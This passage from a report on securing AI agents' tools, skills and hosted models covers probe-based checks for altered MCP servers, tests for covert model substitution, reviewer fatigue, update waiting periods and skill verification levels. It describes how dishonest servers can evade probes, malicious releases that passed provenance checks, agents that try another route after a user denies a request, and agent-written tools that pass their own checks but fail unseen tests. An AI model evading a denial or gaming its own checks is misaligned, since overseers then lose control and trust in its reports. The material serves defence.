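### How many probes are enough

Suppose the genuine tool is among the candidates. Chen and colleagues prove that the closest candidate behaves correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

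m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ).

- m is the number of probes.
- n is the number of tools originally in the registry, and k is the number of imitations added, so n + k is the number of candidates.
- γ is the margin, the smallest amount by which a wrong tool's expected distance exceeds the genuine tool's.
- δ is the accepted probability of choosing a wrong tool.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to differ from its expected value. The chance that at least one candidate's average is off by ε or more is at most 2(n + k)e^(−2mε²). If every average is off by less than γ/2, the genuine tool remains the closest. Setting ε = γ/2 and keeping the chance of error below δ gives the formula.

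For 9 candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(2 × 9/0.05) = ln 360 ≈ 5.886.

| Margin γ | Calculation | Probes needed | Calls to all nine candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2/0.25) × 5.886 ≈ 47.1 | 48 | 432 |
| 0.1 | (2/0.01) × 5.886 ≈ 1,177.2 | 1,178 | 10,602 |

Subtle changes therefore take many probes to rule out. Adding enough imitations to double the number of candidates to 18 raises the number of probes only from 48 to 53. Fewer probes than the formula requires may be enough in practice, but no number will be enough if the margin is zero.

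### Seven changed tools in eleven weeks

Chen and colleagues sent probes to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers and recorded the answers, then repeated the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Every server's recorded version number stayed the same, but the answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
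| A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation | Distance rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 by day 55 | Apparently the service it queries, but the exact cause is unknown |
| Two file tools and one tool from a reference server | The form of error messages | A reinstall that could bring in a different version of an unpinned library |

None of these changes was evidence of an attack. The researchers excluded three more tools because the apparent changes came from their own test setup.

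The reinstalled tools had fixed version numbers, but the toolkit behind them accepted two major versions of a validation library. A lockfile with a hash for every dependency would have kept the library the same, but it would not have prevented the other four changes, which came from external data or services.

In the final round, a simple decision rule using up to 32 probes per tool refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, which put the threshold above the largest possible distance, so the rule could not have refused them.

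### Altered tools in a working agent

The researchers also tested whether the check protects an agent. They chose 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a set of tests for agents that use MCP tools, and replaced four calculation and conversion servers with altered copies. The copies kept the same definitions but returned some wrong answers.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among calls the researchers could verify | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
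| Tasks affected by a wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The check blocked no calls to the genuine servers. The benchmark's task success score was 100% with and without the altered tools, so an operator who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

All 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools that passed every time. One computes the determinant of a stored matrix. The probes named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error. A hand-written probe that first created a matrix might have exposed the change. The other tool converts several units in one call. The program could generate only seven different probes for its complicated input, and none used an altered conversion.

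Each check used about 502 calls. A simpler comparison, which gives identical answers a distance of 0 and all others 1, needed far fewer. With at most 32 probes per check, it left 22 wrong answers and 8 affected tasks. It works well for stable tools because one wrong field counts as a full difference. For other tools, a timestamp that the program failed to remove would make every answer look wrong.

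In a separate test on 38 tools, the researchers altered one answer in twenty. The original check accepted 14 of 22 local tools with this change, even when it used every stored probe. It also rejected all 16 tools whose error messages the researchers had harmlessly reworded, so a company would have to record new reference answers after such an update.

### Structural checks in the Unbrowse marketplace

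Checking only the structure of the responses takes less work. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a marketplace of skills that let agents use the internal interfaces behind websites. Every six hours, a program on each agent's machine sends read-only requests and compares the structure of the responses with a stored description. If a field has disappeared or changed type, the program marks that interface for another check.

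This can reveal a broken skill within hours, but it would miss a wrong price in the correct field. The system counts repeated failures, although Tham and colleagues had not finished connecting the count to a rule that automatically marks unreliable skills.

### Testing a hosted model with random answers

A hosted model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't show that the model has changed. The operator has to compare two large sets of answers and judge whether both could have come from the same model.

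Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. Let P be a collection of answers from a trusted copy of the model, and Q a collection from the hosted service. The test computes

D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2s(P, Q),

where s is the average similarity between answers to the same prompt, based on how many characters match at the same positions. If both collections come from the same model, answers are about as similar between collections as within them, and D is close to zero.

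To test whether a value of D could be due to chance, the operator can pool the answers, split them randomly into two new groups and compute D again, repeating this many times. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.004. Such a large difference would be rare if the model were the same, but this does not mean there is a 99.6% chance that the provider replaced the model.

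A high p-value doesn't prove that the models are identical, because the test can miss differences. With about 10 answers per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as lower numerical precision and further training. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published versions, though the test could not establish why. Each audit cost less than $1.

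Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that define the model, so the researchers could run their own reference copy. For a closed model, the operator can only compare new answers with answers it collected earlier from the same service. This comparison can reveal a change since approval, but not whether the provider was running the advertised model at the time of approval.

### Watching a model over time

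Repeated tests cause false alarms even when the model has not changed. An operator who tested every hour and raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 would get about 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining evidence from successive tests and raising an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. The system it describes sends 800 short requests every few hours.

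In controlled tests, the method detected a different model, a new version and lower numerical precision at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. One alarm on a live service was caused by a switch to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so an alarm can be correct even if the provider has kept the same model.

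In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes with only about 15 requests per check. They look for prompts where two tokens (words or parts of words) are almost equally likely to begin the answer. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change to the model can make it choose the same one every time. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to a different model. Checking one of these low-priced services every hour would cost about $0.52 a year.

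Some providers also return the probability of each token. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), these probabilities can reveal a change to the model as small as a single step of further training, using one token of input and one of output.

A provider could also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that would be unusually surprising if they came from the advertised model. For each answer it computes

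z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An honest provider may use its own temperature or system prompt, which tends to shift the scores of all answers together. The method adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers with z above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these answers than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* flagged each honest service in the main test at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older methods, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, detected no substitutions in the short-answer settings where the researchers compared them. But in one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected an earlier release of the same model when that release wrote 10% of the answers, and detected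 it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so the operator could not use it on a closed model.

In a coding agent, tool choices may identify the underlying model better than wording does. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each tool in prepared situations. Small prompt changes rarely alter these choices, but can make a text-based test wrongly flag an honest provider. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its evaluation.

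All of these tests judge a collection of answers and can't show which model wrote a particular one. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such tests with methods that require the provider to share the random seed, the starting value for the model's random choices.

### Changes that test inputs miss

Checking answers misses harmful actions that don't change them. The postmark-mcp backdoor would probably have passed such a check, because the tool still sent each email and reported success. Attesting an agent's actions, as described earlier, could reveal unexpected traffic from the operator's own server, but not from the tracker company's machines.

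A dishonest server could also try to recognise the probes and answer only those correctly. If it gives genuine answers to a share ρ of inputs, the chance that at least one of m random probes receives an altered answer is 1 − ρᵐ. For ρ = 0.9, that chance is about 81% with 16 probes and 99% with 44. It falls to zero if the attacker already knows the probes. ProbeID's agent test used every stored probe at each check, so a server that kept a log could learn them all. To test models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that resemble ordinary requests, so that a provider can't easily send them to a better model.

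Probes can also cost money or change the data they are meant to test, as when testing `close_issue` closes an issue. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that increased with every call, and the genuine tool's second set of answers differed completely from its first. Starting a fresh copy for each test fixed this. To do the same, the operator of the coding agent would need a resettable test account from the tracker company. Slow tools are another obstacle. Sending 96 probes to a public weather service took about four minutes.

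The reference answers may come from a compromised tool. If the tracker's server was already returning altered priorities when the tool was approved, the program would store them as correct and later reject the repaired version.

### Identical bytes and acceptable behaviour

A matching hash covers all of a program's code, including parts that run only in rare cases. Comparing the program's answers with expected ones is a weaker check, because different code could give the same answers on the inputs tested and behave differently on others.

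| Situation | Hash of the program | Answers to test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| New code changes many answers | Detects the change | Usually detects the change |
| New code changes answers only for one secret input | Detects the change | Almost certainly misses it |
| New code secretly copies data but gives the same answers | Detects the change | Misses it |
| The program stays the same but its data source changes | Misses it | Can detect it if the answers change |
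| A harmless rewrite gives the same answers | Raises an alarm | Accepts it |
| The program was already malicious at approval | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The company can use both methods on its local code-search server, but for the bug tracker it can examine only the answers. Neither method shows that the behaviour the company originally approved was acceptable.

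## Deciding what to do when a component is new or has changed

When the company re-checks a component and its hash matches the reference value, the agent can carry on. If the hash differs, someone has to decide whether to accept the change, which is usually an ordinary update. If there is no reference value, the company has to decide how far to trust a component that nobody has approved.

### How often components change

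Tool servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools the servers first offered and deprecated another 22.1%. A client that had pinned the first definitions would have reported more than half of them as changed or missing, even if none of the changes were malicious.

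Liu and colleagues also tested remote servers once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute the decline mainly to compatibility problems that arose as the servers changed. A checker that treated every failed connection as tampering would have flagged almost half of the servers in the last week.

Skills seem to change much less. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the versions of software-engineering skills on ClawHub, a public skill registry. Most of the skills (969) had only one version, and only 12 had more than 20. The highest count was 72, but some long histories included repeated releases with no real change. The coding agent's operator should therefore expect many more alerts about the agent's tool servers than about its two skills.

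### What a thousand alerts contain

If, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 changes were malicious, a perfect change detector would report all 1,000, and only one alert would concern an attack. A developer who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 83 hours to read them all.

A scanner that looks for malicious content could shorten the list. Let p be the share of changes that are malicious, s the share of malicious changes that the scanner flags, and f the share of harmless changes that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged changes that are really malicious is

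ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the result is about 8%. The developer would read only 11 alerts per 1,000 changes, but about ten of them would be false, and the scanner would miss one attack in ten. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, cites a survey in which package registry operators named false alarms as a major barrier to automatic scanning.

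### Whether reviewers notice the dangerous change

People who see many harmless requests may stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

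Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they may have been less careful than with their own code. Anthropic also used the results to promote its automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The prompts were about commands, so the rates may differ for prompts about changed components.

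Code review shows a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over a similar period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the additional approvals.

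An alert should also show the reviewer what the change does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine whatever the script contains. An alert that reports only a mismatch in `migrate.py` likewise looks the same whatever the change does. The company should show the changed lines and any new permissions. It can also sort some changes automatically. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites AutoGuard, a program that compares two versions of a web interface's description and flags changes to its methods, parameters and responses.

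Grouping changes into one review might also help users read them more carefully. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is weak evidence that they read the plans more carefully, because they may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Responses to a mismatch

The company has at least seven ways to respond, and it can combine them.

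| Response | What the company does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops the agent from using the changed component | Tasks that need the component fail, even if the change is harmless |
| Quarantine | Keeps the new version away from the agent while somebody examines it | The agent needs an old version to use in the meantime, which a remote server may not offer |
| Roll back | Restores the approved version | Old flaws return, and the old version may no longer run |
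| Staged rollout | Gives the update to one agent and compares its results with the others' | That agent is exposed, and tests can miss a backdoor |
| Automatic acceptance | Accepts an update if its signer and provenance match the approved ones | An attacker who controls the publisher's build process gets in |
| Human re-approval | Asks a developer to read the change | Reviewing takes time, and attention declines |
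| Waiting period | Holds a new release for several days | Security fixes arrive later |

To be able to roll back, the company should keep a complete container image of each approved local server, not just a record of its version number. Liu and colleagues found that old MCP servers often failed because web addresses or other software they depended on had changed. An image can't restore an outside service that has shut down. An older release may also behave less safely, as with the GitHub server that created public repositories by default.

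Accepting an update can make the agent worse at its work. Liu and colleagues gave 12 models 201 tasks that required several tools. They then had one language model modify the servers to imitate real updates and a second score how well each agent completed its tasks, from 1 to 10. The last column below comes from a separate test with 50 real older versions.

| Model | Score with original tools | Score after five rounds of changes | Decline | Decline on real older versions |
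|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.3% | 4.1% |

New tools and rewritten descriptions caused some of the largest losses, while removing tools or parameters made little difference. Giving GPT-5.4 a memory module recovered almost half of its loss.

The researchers wrote the tasks for the original tools and kept only those that agents could solve with them. Agents might therefore score lower with any other version, newer or older. The results on real older versions are consistent with this and suggest that rolling back also lowers performance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may adapt better. The smaller decline for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

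A staged rollout lets the company measure how many of its own tasks an update breaks. If the update breaks a share b of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n randomly chosen tasks is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 5%, the company needs to test 59 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, assuming that they all worked reliably before the update.

### Accepting an update automatically

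A company could avoid many reviews by accepting any update with the expected signer, source repository and build workflow, but such an update could still be malicious. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the build standard described earlier, attackers published 84 malicious packages on May 11, 2026 through the real release process of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries.

The attackers ran their code in TanStack's repository through a badly configured workflow. The code altered a cache of packages that the release workflow later loaded. It then took the release workflow's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish 84 packages. Their provenance records named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a rule that compared those fields would have accepted all of them.

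A build service that met SLSA Level 3 would have blocked the altered cache, but npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, which was another clue, but standard provenance checks don't examine whether a run succeeded.

Automatic rules also reject good releases. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested an optional setting in pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. The setting refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package, such as a release without provenance when an earlier one had it.

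With this setting, pnpm could not install 16 of 1,000 popular packages or 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. A maintainer had published this security fix for an older version by hand.

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases in total. The rule flagged 17 of the releases, but the attackers could have evaded it for 15 of those by adding evidence of their own. It could not flag the other 24 because their packages had no earlier evidence to compare with.

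Requiring an identical signing identity produced far more alerts. Among packages with at least two releases signed with short-lived certificates, 75.8% triggered an alert at some point, largely because the certificate names a branch or release tag in the source repository. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the figure to 13.9%.

If the company exempts a blocked release, it should name the exact version. Exempting every release of axios, a popular library for web requests, to allow the genuine version 0.30.3 would also have allowed the attacker's version 0.30.4.

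### Waiting before accepting a release

A waiting period gives other people time to discover an attack. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Willison (2026) lists similar options in package installers including pnpm, Yarn, uv and npm, most of them added since September 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that seven days was the most common choice among early adopters.

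Short waits work well against attacks on popular packages. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. By default, pnpm 11 waits one day but accepts a release less than a day old if no older one fits. Setting the wait explicitly removes this exception in recent versions.

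Some malicious components last much longer:

| Malicious component | Time until removal or public warning | Would a 3-day wait have avoided it? | Would a 14-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chalk` and `debug`, two npm packages | About 2 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor | About 11 hours | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | 9 days | No | Yes |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 22 days after the attacker added the setup document | No | No |
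| A PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials | More than three and a half years | No | No |

The two-hour figure comes from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, and *CHASE* describes the PyPI package. These five cases suggest that a wait chosen for popular packages may be too short for less closely watched tool servers and skills, though they are not a representative sample. At Workloft, Alfred and Bob wait 14 days before re-approving a changed skill, unless somebody gives a written reason to override the rule.

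A waiting period can't delay changes to the code on a remote server such as the bug tracker's.

### Urgent security fixes

While a security fix waits, the agent keeps running the flawed version. Suppose a release is malicious with probability p, and a wait of w days would expose a share c of malicious releases. Suppose also that the release fixes a serious flaw with probability q, and that attackers have a probability a of exploiting that flaw on the company's server each day. If both kinds of attack would do equal damage and a is small, waiting reduces the total risk when

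pc > qaw.

Suppose p = 0.001 and w = 1. Based on Santos-Grueiro's 36 out of 41 releases, c is about 0.88, so pc = 0.00088. For an ordinary release, with invented values of q = 0.05 and a = 0.001, the right side is 0.00005, so waiting is safer. If the release is known to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, q is 1. With a = 0.05, the right side becomes 0.05, so the company should install the fix immediately.

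Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, but it treats an update as a security update only after someone publishes an advisory about the flaw. If a developer releases a fix on Monday and the advisory appears a week later, an ordinary update with a three-day wait could arrive on Thursday, four days before the security update.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that, in the Java packages it examined, the median time from a fix's release to its adoption was 73.2 days with security updates and 10.4 days with ordinary version updates. Teams that turn on ordinary updates may also maintain their software more actively, which may explain part of the difference. The company should use both kinds of update and confirm urgent fixes in an independent advisory database, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as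 a security fix.

### When the checking service is down

If the machine that stores the reference values stops responding, the agent can either stop too, which is called failing closed, or continue without the check, which is called failing open. Failing closed means an outage interrupts the agent's work, while failing open lets an attacker disable the check by cutting the connection.

A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. At 360 tool calls an hour, an agent that failed open would make about 3,150 unchecked calls in that time. The added risk would be small if outages and attacks were unrelated, but an attacker who can cause an outage can choose when calls go unchecked.

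The company can choose a different policy for each action:

| What the agent tries to do during an outage | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|
| Use a component that passed its last check | Allow it for a limited time, such as an hour |
| Load a new or changed component | Refuse |
| Take an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email | Hold the action until the service returns or a person approves it |

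Falling back to human approval lets some work continue, but a long outage would produce the kind of repeated approval prompts that made Anthropic's testers less careful. Failing closed also becomes more disruptive if the checker often raises false alarms, as Keylime did after ordinary system updates.

### Packages, skills and sub-agents without a reference value

The simplest policy for a new component is trust on first use, which some clients already apply to tool definitions. However, if the first copy is malicious, every later check will still pass.

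An allowlist, which names the packages and versions that the coding agent may install without asking, is stricter. If the agent needs `table-reader` and it isn't on the list, the agent has to wait or find another solution. The list is useful only if its entries are narrow. Anthropic reports that almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which can install or run almost anything.

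The company could allow a package that isn't on the list to be installed for one task only. The installer would choose an exact version older than the waiting period, search for known warnings, and add the package's hash to the SBOM. The agent would then run the package in a separate container without credentials. Deleting the container afterwards would keep the unreviewed package out of the agent's normal setup.

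An approved skill can install an unapproved package. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script named a package but no version. An attacker could publish a malicious release of that package after the review, and the skill would install it without any change to the skill's own files. Pinning the package version would prevent this.

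Permissions that expire at the end of a session limit the damage from a mistaken approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish approval of a single action from broader permission for a session or longer. It also notes that agents look for another way to do the same thing when a user denies a request. If a developer refuses one download command, the agent may try a different program, so blocking the network destination is more reliable than blocking a particular command.

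A skill that the agent writes for itself has no publisher and no approved version. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, compare systems that create such skills. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tests a skill before saving it, while AutoSkill has a language model judge it. These checks may show that a skill works, but not that it is safe. An agent's own tests can also be too easy. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites research in which tools written by agents passed checks during the session more often than they passed separate tests the agents had not seen.

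A periodic scan can easily miss short-lived sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task. If a sub-agent runs for 40 seconds and scans happen every five minutes, there is only a 13% chance that a scan will happen while it is running. The company should instead check each sub-agent when it starts, comparing its prompt, model name and tools with an approved template.

Badhe and colleagues' rule for skills could also limit a sub-agent's tools. The sub-agent would start only if its current task permits every tool it requests (T ⊆ A, where T is the set of requested tools and A the set of permitted ones). A sub-agent that searches the code would receive the code-search tool but not `close_issue`.

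### Verification levels for skills

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a more complete scheme in which every skill has a signed manifest that lists its capabilities, such as reading a folder or posting to a channel, and its verification level. The level determines when a person must approve an action that the agent's software can't undo by itself.

| Level | What somebody has verified | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
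|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about the skill's behaviour | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and endorsed its list of capabilities | When the action is outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to cause damage | When the action is outside the list |
| Formal | A computer-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | When the action is outside the list |

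A skill with only a valid signature stays at the unverified level. Metere describes the formal level as a future goal. The paper is inconsistent about actions outside the list, because another passage says the software should deny them without asking anyone.

The operator sets the levels before the session starts, and the software doesn't load a skill if any check fails. The agent can't change a loaded skill or raise its level during the session. If it tries to edit one, a person has to approve the edit, and the log records the hashes before and after. The edited skill then needs new verification before the next session. A skill that the coding agent wrote while fixing a bug would also have to wait for a new session and would start as unverified.

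The levels are meant to keep the number of approval requests manageable. Suppose 5% of the coding agent's 360 calls an hour are irreversible. If all its skills are unverified, a developer receives 18 requests an hour and reaches 50 in less than three hours. If verified skills cover 90% of those actions, the developer receives fewer than two an hour. Both percentages are invented, but they show why Metere considers it unworkable to require approval for every irreversible action.

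To test a skill, Metere compares the changes it made with the log of approved actions. Let D be the collection of changes observed in a set of test files, and S the collection of actions that the log lists as approved and completed. Each entry contains an operation and its target, and the skill passes if

D = S.

If the log shows approval to delete `old-report` but `payroll` has disappeared, the approved and actual changes differ and the skill fails. If someone approves an edit to `payroll` and the skill writes false figures there, the skill still passes because the operation and target match. The comparison also misses a skill that secretly reads and sends data without changing any files.

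Metere tested this comparison in 27,000 simulated runs. One-fifth were normal, and the rest contained a planted fault, such as a change without approval or a false log entry. The comparison found every fault and raised no false alarms. This is unsurprising, because every planted fault created a difference between D and S.

A second test used 9,724 messages to Discord and Telegram, about half of which language models had written as attacks. Metere's open-source software, which combines the comparison with other filters, stopped 76.3% of the attacks without blocking legitimate messages. Adding a program that monitors behaviour raised the share stopped to 80.2% but also blocked 0.6% of legitimate messages. Metere attributes the misses to messages in which the model had failed to write a real attack.

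Neither test included human reviewers or measured how many approval requests the levels save. The scheme also assigns a level to each skill separately, so two verified skills could still form the kind of dangerous combination that Kurtz and Krawiecka describe.
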